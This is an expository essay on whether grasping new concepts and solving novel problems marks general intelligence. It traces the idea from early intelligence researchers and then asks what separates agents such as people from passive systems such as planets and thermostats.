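# Comprehending new concepts and solving novel problems as a criterion for general intelligence

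## What the criterion says and where it comes from

General intelligence is intelligence that works across many kinds of problem rather than just one. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and researchers on animal behaviour and artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted the term. No standard definition exists. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, ranging from the ability to think abstractly to whatever intelligence tests measure.

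Many of these definitions nonetheless share the idea that an intelligent being can cope with things it has not met before. The criterion is a more demanding version of this idea, requiring that a general intelligence be able to grasp new concepts, apply them correctly and thereby solve novel problems.

### The three parts

A concept is a mental or computational unit used to sort cases and draw inferences about them. Suppose a woman can multiply and divide but has never heard of prime numbers. A friend tells her that a prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. If she understands this, she has acquired a new concept, which is the first part of the criterion.

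She then applies the concept correctly to some numbers. She counts 7 and 11 as prime, rejects 9 because 3 divides it, and accepts 2 although it is even. A second learner might hear the same sentence, notice that most of the examples are odd, and conclude that "prime" means "odd". He would get 7 and 11 right, and 9 and 2 wrong. The criterion needs to require correct application separately because he too has acquired a new concept, but the wrong one.

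Next the friend points out that 3, 5 and 7 are three odd numbers in a row, all of them prime, and asks whether this ever happens again. Nobody has taught her the answer. She could check 9, 11, 13, then 11, 13, 15 and so on, but she would only find more failures and never settle the question. She sees that any run of three odd numbers contains exactly one multiple of 3, because adding 2 twice takes a number through all three remainders on division by 3. The only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself, so a run of three primes has to contain 3. The only other run of positive odd numbers that contains 3 is 1, 3, 5, and 1 is not prime, so it never happens again.

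A problem is novel if the solver cannot solve it by recalling a stored answer or repeating a practised procedure. This one was novel for the woman, but it would not be for a student who read the proof last week. The word "thereby" in the criterion means that the solver must use the new concept to reach the answer, as she did. A lucky guess of "no, never" would have been just as correct but would have shown nothing about her grasp of primes.

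### From adaptability to fluid intelligence

The oldest part of the criterion is solving novel problems. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) credited its modern form to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution. Spencer saw life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations" and intelligence as the mental part of that adjustment. Later writers who wanted to distinguish humans from other animals attributed routine behavior to instinct and reserved intelligence for new and individual emergencies.

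The German psychologist William Stern turned this into the definition that most later ones echo. In *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, finished in 1912 and published in English in 1914, he defined intelligence as a person's general capacity "consciously to adjust his thinking to new problems and conditions of life". He distinguished it from talent, calling talent a "material" efficiency and intelligence a "formal" one. He presumably meant that talent is tied to a particular subject matter, while intelligence can be applied to any.

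In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium of leading American testers, Colvin called Stern's wording somewhat too narrow. He preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn, partly because he thought Stern's version put too much weight on problems and partly because he wanted to count animals that learn only by trial and error as intelligent. In the same symposium, Rudolf Pintner stayed closer to Stern and spoke of adapting to "relatively new situations in life".

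A year later, in *Intelligence?*, the American clinical psychologist Lightner Witmer (1922) went further than Stern by defining intelligence as the ability to solve a new problem. An old problem counts as new to anyone who does not yet know how to solve it. For Witmer, someone who can solve new problems in one field has specialised intelligence, and general intelligence increases with the range of fields in which a person can do this. On this account, the woman with the primes has shown some intelligence, but whether it is general depends on what she can do with new concepts in other fields, such as law or cookery.

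Spearman was scathing about definitions of intelligence as adaptation. He complained that "adaptation" meant the survival of the race to Spencer, the fulfilment of a purpose to Stern and the discovery of truth to others, so everyone could accept the same formula while meaning something different by it. His better objection was that even an unambiguous formula would give only the purpose of intelligence, without specifying which mental operations do the adapting. This objection applies less to the criterion than to Stern's definition, because the criterion includes at least one intermediate step, in which the solver uses a concept to reach the answer.

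Spearman also proposed three basic processes by which a mind arrives at anything new. First, a person can observe what goes on in her own mind. Second, given two ideas, she can bring to mind a relation between them, as when someone notices that beer tastes a little like weak quinine. Third, given one idea and a relation, she can bring to mind the related idea, as when someone hears a note and imagines the note a fifth higher. The learner of primes uses the second process when she holds 3 and 9 in mind and sees that 3 divides 9, and the third when she starts from 91 and looks for a number that divides it. Spearman claimed that these processes make up all human cognition apart from simply reproducing what is already in memory. In the book, he supports this very broad claim mostly by pointing out that nobody had yet produced a counterexample.

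In 1943 Raymond Cattell, a British-American psychologist, divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and it depends little on schooling. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill. His former student John Horn illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? Someone who learned algebra in school uses crystallized intelligence to write an equation. Horn imagined a boy too young for algebra who uses fluid intelligence instead. The boy reasons that half of the two-legged patients wear no shoes and the other half wear two, so they average one shoe each. The one-legged patients also wear one each, so the answer must be 100.

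The criterion draws on both of Cattell's abilities, though it leans towards the fluid one. Working out the question about three odd primes takes fluid reasoning. Once the woman has done it, she knows the result and the concept of a prime, and she will draw on crystallized intelligence the next time somebody asks. Horn similarly described crystallized ability as a residue left when a person applies fluid ability to what a culture teaches.

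Definitions of intelligence have included novelty ever since. Beckmann, Birney and Sternberg (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct*, trace one line of thought from Stern through Spearman and Cattell to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a current classification of human abilities. In that model, fluid reasoning covers "on the spot" problems that learned habits and scripts alone will not solve. Beckmann and colleagues also complain that items in ordinary tests seldom require anyone to change their mindset or break out of a routine, so the tests reflect the idea less well than the definitions do.

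The part of the criterion about concepts became prominent separately. In the 1990s, fifty-two experts signed a statement, which Legg and Hutter reprint, that describes intelligence as including the ability to "comprehend complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience". According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, this is the most widely accepted verbal definition, though agreement is not unanimous. The statement lists comprehension alongside problem solving but doesn't explain how they connect. An older definition in Legg and Hutter's collection, by the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys, comes closer to connecting them because it refers to acquiring information and conceptual skills, combining them, and using them in new contexts.

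### A version for minds in general

These psychologists were all describing people, and Stern included consciousness in his definition. A recent definition, from a participant in an online forum debate about AI, drops both restrictions. He described general intelligence as the ability to add new concepts in a controlled way and to use each one fluently to solve problems as soon as it is learned. He observed that a pocket calculator has no possible state in which it has just learned a new branch of physics.

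On his account, this requires a way to build a description of any new environment, including abstract ones, and a planning method that can take any such description as input. A mind with only the first could form the concept of a prime number, but it would not know what to do with it until it had learned through reward and failure which actions work.

To show that people also have the planning part, he imagined erasing a person's memory of noughts and crosses, telling her the rules, and giving her an hour to think before she plays a machine that moves at random. She would win comfortably, and not by trial and error alone, even in her head, because looking at the rules is enough to suggest that the centre square is worth having. He contrasted this with an animal that tastes a strange fruit and learns in that single act both what the fruit is and whether it is good.

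Another participant was not persuaded, replying that AI researchers already call planning with learned abstractions model-based reinforcement learning, and that other animals appear to do it too. The participant suggested that humans may have an advantage because language and culture give them better concepts to plan with, in which case no special algorithm is needed. Neither side offered an experiment. The thought experiment does make it plausible that people can use a concept from a description alone, before any practice. It does not settle whether they do this with one general method or many learned ones, but the criterion does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what a mind can do, regardless of the mechanism.

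### Learning ability, skill and success

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes the ability to solve particular problems, such as playing chess or proving theorems, from the ability to acquire such abilities. People call both "intelligence" in everyday speech, which does little harm when they are describing humans, because in humans the two are closely linked. The distinction matters more for machines, since engineers have built many systems that are strong in one domain but can hardly learn. Wang therefore proposes to call the problem-specific ability "skill" and to keep "intelligence" for the general-purpose capability by which a system obtains its skills.

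Colvin had already pointed out that a vocabulary test requires little ingenuity, and that it reveals learning ability only if we assume everyone taking it had the same opportunity to learn the words. That assumption is acceptable when comparing pupils at the same school, but it clearly fails when comparing a child with a machine that stores a dictionary.

Wang's proposal conflicts with one of the criterion's two main rivals, the view that intelligence is a broad set of skills a system already has. The AI researcher Hassan Masum and his colleagues put this view concisely when they took "doing well at a broad range of tasks" as an empirical definition of intelligence. The definition is attractive because anyone can check whether a system meets it by setting tasks and counting successes. How the system acquired its skills does not matter, so a machine that had memorised a wide enough range of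 solutions would qualify without ever having understood anything new.

The other rival is Legg and Hutter's own definition, according to which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is a system that chooses among possible actions in light of a goal. Legg and Hutter have also expressed their definition as a formula, as the AI researcher François Chollet has done for the efficiency of learning. They hold that learning and understanding are implicit in the definition because these capacities enable an agent to succeed in many environments. Their definition therefore differs from the criterion by treating the grasp of new concepts as a means to success. They would have to count an agent that could succeed as widely by other means as equally intelligent.

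Facts alone may not be able to decide between these views. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of a vague everyday notion can be more or less satisfactory but not right or wrong. Carnap judged definitions by their similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity. Chen applies these tests to six current definitions, including reward optimisation and learning efficiency, and prefers one based on prediction and the ability to benefit from it. He also faults a dictionary entry for relying on "understand" and "learn well", which are hardly clearer than "intelligence". The same objection can be made to the criterion, because "grasp" and "correctly" are not precise enough to use until someone says what would count as failing to grasp a concept or applying it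 wrongly.

### Three readings

People who endorse the criterion do not always mean the same thing by it. The capacity to grasp and use new concepts might be necessary for general intelligence, sufficient for it, or only evidence of it. If it is only evidence, its presence makes general intelligence more likely and its absence makes general intelligence less likely, but neither is conclusive.

Write G for "the system has general intelligence" and C for "the system has the capacity". On the necessary reading, G implies C. On the sufficient reading, C implies G. The evidence reading needs only that the capacity be more common among general intelligences than among other systems:

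P(C | G) > P(C | not G)

This is a weak requirement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10 out of 100 systems are generally intelligent, and that 8 of those 10 have the capacity, as do 8 of the other 90. The capacity is then not necessary for general intelligence, since 2 generally intelligent systems lack it, and not sufficient, since 8 systems have it without being generally intelligent. Yet learning that a system has the capacity raises the probability that it is generally intelligent from 10 per cent to 50 per cent (8 out of 16), and learning that it lacks the capacity lowers the probability to about 2 per cent (2 out of 84). Either of the stronger readings implies the inequality, provided that some systems that are not generally intelligent lack the capacity, but the inequality implies neither of them.

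The word "must" in the criterion states the necessary reading. Witmer and Wang make a stronger claim. Each identifies intelligence with an ability to deal with the new, which makes that ability both necessary and sufficient. Wang's remarks on extraterrestrials, however, are useful even to someone who accepts only the evidence reading. He argues that extraterrestrials would share neither our history nor our talents, so it would be absurd to test them for human-like behaviour, and he recommends checking whether they can adapt to a novel environment.

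A person can accept one reading of the criterion and reject another, as a hypothetical program shows. The program takes in any new definition in arithmetic, applies it without error and settles questions about it that nobody has answered before, but it can do nothing else. Someone who thinks this capacity is necessary for general intelligence can still deny that the program is a general intelligence, because she never claimed the capacity was enough. Someone who thinks the capacity is sufficient has to call the program a general intelligence, or else reply that the capacity was always meant to extend over many fields. That reply is fair, but the more breadth he builds into the capacity, the closer his claim comes to the tautology that general intelligence is sufficient for general intelligence.

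## Why a planet is not an agent, and why being an agent is not enough

To predict where Mars will be in ten years, an astronomer has to solve equations for the gravitational pull of the sun and the other planets. There is no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies that attract one another, so she has a computer calculate it in small steps. Mars follows its path without calculating anything, and if its actual position differs from the predicted one, the prediction is wrong. If solving hard problems is a sign of intelligence, and Mars's motion counts as solving this one, then Mars seems to qualify as more intelligent than the astronomer.

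Mars does not do mathematics, but it is hard to say exactly what the astronomer has that the planet lacks. A planet is the standard example of a passive system, meaning that forces and initial conditions fully explain its behaviour. Unlike an agent, it does not select among possible actions based on a goal. This distinguishes Mars from the astronomer, but the astronomer's brain is also made of matter that obeys physical laws, so we still need to explain what "selecting" consists of.

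### Does the solar system compute?

In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang think it is a mistake to say that the astronomer's computer computes and Mars does not. Their interest comes from the computational theory of mind, which holds that a person has mental states and a rock does not because the person's brain computes things that the rock doesn't. Anyone who holds that theory must explain what it is for a physical thing to compute something.

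Campbell and Yang favour the counterfactual account. Take a pocket device that doubles numbers. Its physical inputs are key presses and its physical outputs are patterns on a display, and an interpretation M pairs each of these with a number. The device computes doubling if, for every input i that it could receive, it would reliably end up in the state

M⁻¹(f(M(i)))

where f is the doubling function. Reading from the inside out, M turns the press of the 7 key into the number 7, f doubles it to 14, and M⁻¹ turns 14 back into a pattern on the display. The account is called counterfactual because it covers all the inputs the device could have received as well as those it did. Without that requirement, computing would be far too easy. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a mapping onto the actual course of events were enough, every object would compute every function,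 since one can always pair an object's successive states with the steps of a chosen computation after the event.

The solar system passes the stricter test. The input is the positions, velocities and masses of all its bodies at one time, and the output is their state at a later time. The function f is the laws of motion, and M pairs physical quantities with the variables in those laws. If the bodies had started somewhere else, they would still have moved according to the laws. Nobody can rearrange the planets to check this, so Campbell and Yang imagine God's hand doing it. They point out that a laptop would likewise keep its dispositions on a world where the only intelligent inhabitants were ants too weak to press the keys. The solar system therefore computes the laws of motion, and by the same reasoning every deterministic physical system computes some function.

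Most philosophers regard that conclusion as a reason to reject the account. Jack Copeland tried to avoid it by adding two conditions, which he took from Alan Turing's description of an abstract computing machine. A computer must have an architecture, such as a tape and a head that reads and writes on it, and an algorithm, the set of instructions that the architecture carries out. A physical thing computes only if its states match those of some machine with both. The match must be specifiable in advance and must also hold for other inputs. Copeland considered an algorithm for the laws of motion that works by shifting the digits in a register one place to the right. The solar system contains no registers, and he challenged anyone who still thought it computes to describe its architecture and algorithm.

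Campbell and Yang answer with a very simple machine, a cellular automaton. This is a loop of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all update together at every step. In the elementary version, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Each of the eight combinations of three cells can lead to either 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of rules. At least one of these sets can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Campbell and Yang instead let each cell's next state depend on every cell in the loop, and they add a fixed marker so that each cell has an identifiable place.

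They then lay imaginary rulers across the solar system. Each ruler is divided into stretches marked 0 or 1, and the mark where the Earth falls shows roughly where it is along a line. Rulers with shorter stretches narrow this down. With three rulers in each of two directions, the Earth's position might read 110000, and a moment later 011000. Rules that turn the first pattern into the second are easy to write. More rulers encode the other bodies, velocities and masses, and a complete set of rules covers every possible pattern. The solar system now matches the automaton step by step, with the loop as its architecture and the rules as its algorithm.

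Copeland might object that the automaton, unlike the solar system, could have run a different program, such as one for chess. Campbell and Yang reply that the boundary between a machine's fixed architecture and its changeable program is a matter of convention. An engineer can weld a switch in the off position, padlock it there or attach a "do not touch" notice, and in each case the switch may count as part of the architecture. One can therefore redescribe the automaton with its rules built in, so that, like the solar system, it can do only one thing.

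This meets Copeland's challenge as worded, but only partly meets its intent. Someone must work out where every pattern leads before writing the rules, so the algorithm is in effect a vast list of answers and doesn't explain how the solar system arrives at them. The match is also imperfect, because however fine the rulers are, two slightly different arrangements can produce the same pattern now and different patterns a moment later, and no fixed rule will then be right about both. Engineers avoid this problem in electronic computers by designing circuits that restore a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1, but planets have no comparable mechanism.

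Even if the argument succeeds completely, it gives little reason to think Mars is intelligent. Campbell and Yang deny that the solar system thinks or feels. In their view, both it and the brain compute, but they compute different things. If their account is right, computing is too common to be a sign of intelligence.

### What a planet cannot get wrong

Gualtiero Piccinini, another opponent of Campbell and Yang, holds that a physical system computes only if it has a purpose. A calculator is for doing sums, so one that shows 5 for 2 + 2 has malfunctioned. On his view, the solar system does not compute because it has no purpose. Campbell and Yang call the assumption behind this "heroic", because philosophers have long tried to explain scientifically what gives a thing a purpose and still do not agree. They also doubt Piccinini's own theory.

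We can answer the puzzle about Mars without that theory, because an astronomer can make mistakes and a planet cannot. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was slowly drifting away from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Some looked for an undiscovered planet that might be pulling on it, and eventually Einstein replaced the theory, but astronomers did not conclude that Mercury had made a mistake. When a planet's motion conflicts with a law, the law is wrong, whereas a learner who calls 9 a prime number is wrong by the definition of a prime.

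The criterion requires a general intelligence to apply concepts correctly, which makes sense only for something that could apply them incorrectly. Mars moves as the equations of motion describe, but it does not solve them, because it cannot get them wrong. The equations are a problem for the astronomer because she wants to know where Mars will be and can get the answer wrong.

This cannot be the whole answer, because a calculator can also malfunction, yet it has no problems of its own. Its errors count as errors because of what its makers and users want from it. Several other tests are meant to identify systems that have goals, or at least behave as if they did.

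### Rules and alternatives inside the system

One proposal is that an agent represents the rule it follows, whereas a planet merely conforms to one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor supplied the background for this idea in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued that the only plausible psychological models of the day presupposed mental representations with a language-like structure. When the woman who has just learned about primes checks whether 91 is one, some version of the definition in her head helps cause what she does. If she had the wrong definition, she would do something else. The law of gravitation describes the orbit of Mars equally well, but Mars contains no version of the law to help cause that orbit.

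Requiring an explicit rule excludes planets, but it may also exclude systems that should count as agents. Some of Fodor's critics think that networks of simple connected units are a better model of the mind, and others think that some mental representations are more like maps or images than sentences. A network can behave as if it followed a rule even though nobody can find the rule written anywhere in it. So the lack of an explicit rule is poor evidence that a system is passive.

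Fodor also proposed a test that does not require looking for a rule inside the system. A planet responds only to properties that appear in the laws of nature, such as mass and distance. A person can respond to a painting because it is a forgery, a property that appears in no law of nature. Fodor held that explaining responses of this second kind requires crediting a creature with representations. But a vending machine rejects foreign coins, and being a foreign coin appears in no law of nature either. The machine does this just by checking physical features such as weight and size. An art expert also relies on physical features, such as brushwork and the chemistry of the paint. To credit the expert with representations but not the machine, one has to say something about how flexibly she uses those features. The distinction then depends on that flexibility rather than on the kind of property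 she responds to.

Another proposal identifies an agent by the alternatives it evaluates internally rather than by its internal rules. In a 2009 online forum exchange, one participant defined an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. The options it considers are what it "could" do, and its preferences determine what it "should" do. His example of a non-agent was a planet, because nothing in a planet evaluates options or predicts their consequences.

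A second participant doubted that this drew a clear line. He said that people are made of meat, and if a theory lets us find preferences in meat, it should also let us find some in a tree or a rock, even if they are ridiculous. He added that a person who has just died can affect the world no more than a tree can, so any remaining difference between their preferences must come from the person's internal structure. The first participant asked whether he disputed that a living brain runs the right kind of computation and a rock does not. He replied that he didn't really dispute it, but had no way to make the judgement precise.

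A third participant raised a cleverer objection. Even a pebble embodies the laws of physics, which determine what it would do in any circumstances, so it contains a network of alternatives. It even has a sort of preference among them, since physical systems tend towards low energy. If this is right, everything in the universe is an agent.

The objection uses "contains" in two senses. It is true of a pebble that it would roll left if someone kicked it from the right. But when someone kicks it from the left and it rolls right, nothing inside it represents the path it did not take. A chess player, by contrast, might think about capturing a pawn, see that she would lose her queen, and move her knight instead. Her thought represents a capture she never makes, and it is part of the reason she moves the knight. Planets and pebbles have no such representations, so the test still excludes them.

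Recognising a stand-in inside an unfamiliar system is still hard, but the participant who brought up the pebble offered a partial remedy. He had argued that a determined observer can read any computation into a rock, though only with an interpretation that gets longer as the computation goes on. A description of the rock as a computer is therefore always longer than one that leaves the computer out.

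### Reaching the same end by another route

If it is hard to tell what is going on inside a system, watching what it does may be easier. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James made the classic suggestion that the mark of a mind is the pursuit of future ends with a choice of means. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it and never go round its edge. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo soon finds a way over it. He can change his path to reach the same end, whereas the filings reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way.

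In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) turns a similar idea into a definition. An optimizing system moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or produce a wrong result. A team of builders is robust in the same way, because they would replace a wall that someone removed overnight.

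A satellite or a planet fails this test because, after a nudge, it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Flint later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states into which a system settles, which would make it an optimizing system. His first judgment is correct for a body that moves under gravity alone, because an ordinary orbit does not draw nearby paths back into itself as a limit cycle does.

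Gravity can still produce optimizing systems. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it aside on the way down. When a reader asked about a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy, Flint agreed that it would qualify too. He added that a large planet close to several smaller ones would also qualify if the smaller ones eventually merged with it. Because of these cases, he accepted that he did not yet have a good definition of agency.

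Flint's own essay offers part of a solution. Suppose a robot in the valley has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball by itself will stop there, but the robot can lift it over. A tiny change to the robot's memory can also give it a different destination for the ball, whereas no change that small will make the ball by itself roll somewhere else. Flint calls this second property retargetability. Merging planets are like the ball without the robot in both respects. They come together because they attract one another, and altering a small part of them would not make them gather somewhere else.

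A reviewer of the essay thought it had left out learning, and defined agency as optimization plus learning. By this definition, an agent can steer many different possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A ball rolling downhill doesn't qualify, because it reaches the bottom only in worlds where the ground slopes the right way. The definition is demanding and close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and it excludes many things that qualify as agents under other tests.

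### Agency as the better prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained agency in terms of how an observer predicts what a thing will do. She can take the physical stance and use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Or she can take the intentional stance, treating the thing as a rational agent and using its supposed beliefs and desires. On this view, to call something an agent is to say that the intentional stance works well for predicting it.

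*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of Dennett's examples to compare the stances. An observer who supposes that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls along a parabola, so she does better to use Newton's laws directly. For a thermostat, it is about equally simple to say that it turns on the heating when the temperature drops below the setting or that it tries to keep the temperature near the setting. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses AlphaGo, a program for the board game go. Its policy network can play at a high level without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win at go" takes six words.

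They then make the comparison precise. They give the two hypotheses equal probability at the start and apply Bayes' rule, which leads to:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

An observer treats a system as a device when she describes it directly by how it reacts to its inputs, and as an agent when she describes it by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered every table of reactions that determines the next move from the previous move and the kind of square ahead. There are 24 combinations of previous move and square, with four possible next moves for each, which gives more than 10¹⁴ tables. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for some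 inefficient moves.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by roughly 900 to one. The margin for the agent hypothesis was even larger when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The route was clumsy, but a device following only a table of reactions would have been very unlikely to reach the balloon at all. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis only after the experimenters allowed for a change of goal.

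Their results make the idea of predictive payoff much more concrete, but they depend on which hypotheses are compared. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but that was not among the four goals they had included. The method also classified a triangle that moved at random as a device, with 92 per cent probability, although neither hypothesis explained its movement well. The experimenters could also steer the triangle along any path they liked, so a person with a purpose may have produced even the most device-like paths. *Agents and Devices* covers only small grids of this kind, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out before trying a related method in more complex settings.

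McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) raise a more basic difficulty in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They consider systems that receive inputs and produce outputs step by step, and prove that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal, given suitable beliefs. The proof relies on the fact that an observer can always attribute to a system the belief that it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure will permanently ruin its chances of success. She could say, for example, that Mars wants to stay on its path and believes that a single wrong turn would be fatal. Being able to describe something as an agent therefore doesn't show that it is one.

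McGregor and colleagues suspect that explanations of this sort are almost never fruitful, but their framework cannot rank them below better ones. The general form of Orseau and colleagues' method can, at least in principle, by giving less weight to goals that take longer to state. A goal that specifies the whole orbit takes as long to state as the orbit itself and predicts nothing beyond it. Giving less weight to longer descriptions also addresses the problem of interpreting a rock as a computer.

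The remedy makes agency depend partly on the observer. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, so on a strictly predictive test people would not look like agents to them. The planet is an easier case, because neither humans nor Martians would predict its orbit any better by attributing desires to it.

In the discussion of jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked why a system whose behaviour fits the intentional stance in familiar circumstances should still fit it in unfamiliar ones. jbkjr replied that one can require the description to hold in new situations too, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. The astronomer who says that her colleague wants to finish a paper can predict a good deal of what he will do in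 an ordinary week, but to predict what he will do when an unknown kind of object appears in the data, she has to know something about how he thinks.

### The thermostat and the wasp

All the tests exclude a single planet in its orbit, but they give different results for some other systems, most of all the thermostat. According to McGregor and colleagues, some authors count such simple feedback systems as agents, as does a leading AI textbook, while others, such as the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, say that a thermostat only behaves in some ways as if it were one.

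Whether a thermostat is an agent matters little for the criterion, because it cannot comprehend new concepts either way. It keeps the room at 20 degrees and turns the heating back on after someone has opened a window. Suppose its owner, who had never heard of an off-peak tariff, learns that electricity is cheaper at night. Once she understands the idea, she heats the house before breakfast and lets it cool during the day. The thermostat distinguishes "too cold" from "warm enough", but it cannot learn to distinguish cheap hours from expensive ones. Someone would have to replace it with a different device or connect it to one.

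The criterion therefore adds a second requirement, which is much harder to meet than the first. A system must be able to pursue an end, because otherwise it has no problem to solve, and it must also be able to acquire new concepts. Mars meets neither requirement, and a thermostat meets at most the first.

Philosophers have often used the digger wasp *Sphex* to make a similar point about animals. The wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the well-known story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. When she comes out, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported repeating this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.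 Her behaviour looks purposeful until the interruption, after which she seems to be following a fixed routine.

The philosopher Fred Keijzer showed in 2013 that retellings had greatly simplified this story. Fabre had found wasps in another colony that stopped inspecting the burrow after two or three interruptions and took the cricket directly inside. But writers in cognitive science kept repeating the version with forty identical trials because it illustrated mindless behaviour so well. The story is weak evidence that wasps, let alone insects in general, are rigid machines.

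The more flexible wasps do not obviously meet the criterion either. A wasp that skips a step after several interruptions may have learned something, or its response may only have faded because it had just occurred. Skipping the step does not show that the wasp has formed a new concept, such as that of an intruder who moves crickets, which it could use in another situation. To find out, an experimenter would have to give it a different problem that the same concept would solve. An animal can learn which of two levers delivers food without forming a new concept of levers or food, so even if the definition of an agent includes learning, being an agent is not enough to meet the criterion.

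McGregor and colleagues describe a limitation of their framework that helps to explain why being an agent is so far from meeting the criterion. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that the number of biscuits squared is 49, even though both beliefs are true in the same circumstances. The framework does not distinguish between these beliefs. Attributing a belief to a system means only that the system behaves consistently with that belief, and the system need not think in those terms. But someone who has the concept of a square can answer questions about the biscuits that someone without it cannot, such as whether they would fill a seven-by-seven tray. We can establish that something is an agent without knowing which concepts it has, if any, but we need to know this to judge whether it meets the criterion.

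Biologists have a similar dispute. A hurricane, like an organism, keeps its form while matter and energy flow through it, but according to *Is Life Just Different?*, a 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, only living things have goals. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, suspects that in many discussions "agency" is just a fancy synonym for an organism's ability to respond in more than one way. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, warns that the word comes from talk about human beings and carries ideas of belief and deliberation that may not apply to a bacterium. Even if every living cell is an agent, it does not follow that a bacterium can comprehend a new concept.

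### Comprehension without goals of one's own

Comprehension may not require agency. Flint cites the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who holds that many intelligent systems are not agents, and gives the example of a system that identifies faces in images. It converts a picture into a label and does nothing to bring about any state of the world. If someone unplugs the camera, it does not try to get another one.

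A face recogniser may have something like the concept of a particular face, since it sorts cases by whether they match that face. It does not meet the criterion, because it cannot take in an unrelated concept and use it to solve a problem. A system that does meet the criterion could sit idle until someone typed in a definition and a question, work out an answer that nobody had given before, and go idle again. It could have no projects and not care whether anyone asked it another question. If it could solve new problems using the definition of a prime, a new point of law and an unfamiliar recipe, it would be odd to deny that it comprehends anything just because it wants nothing.

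Such a system would still have to pursue a goal in a weaker sense. To answer the question about three odd primes, a solver has to give up checking cases and try something else. It chooses one step over another because that step helps answer the question. For the hour this takes, the solver is selecting actions in light of a goal, so it is an agent by the definition used here, even though someone else set the goal. The same is true of a student who doesn't care about primes and only wants to finish her homework.

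It is less certain whether the selection has to be visible inside the system. AlphaGo's policy network plays strong moves without searching through future moves. It counts as an agent by the predictive test, but it is a doubtful case by the test of evaluating alternatives. A network that answered new questions about new concepts in the same direct way would be a doubtful agent for the same reason, but it would meet the criterion. A huge table of stored answers would not meet it, because the answer to a novel problem can't be looked up.

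The criterion does not require a system to devise its own goals, and it would be hard to apply if it did. According to Quanta Magazine, DiFrisco argues that the idea that organisms devise their own goals cannot be tested, except in creatures that can report their mental states. The essay takes a more generous view of the idea and describes a hare that acquires the goal of escaping when a fox appears. One can investigate whether the hare understands anything about foxes without first deciding whether that goal is its own or natural selection's.

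### Intelligence on the scale of a planet

The one serious proposal for attributing intelligence to a planet is *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), by the astrophysicist Adam Frank and his colleagues David Grinspoon and Sara Walker. They suggest that intelligence may operate across a whole planet, by which they mean that collective knowledge is acquired and used on that scale and becomes part of how the planet's connected systems function. They think a mature biosphere may already do something like this, because living things have changed the atmosphere and oceans, which in turn affect what can live there. They regard the Earth's present technology as immature because it alters the planet without yet keeping it in a state that can sustain the technology.

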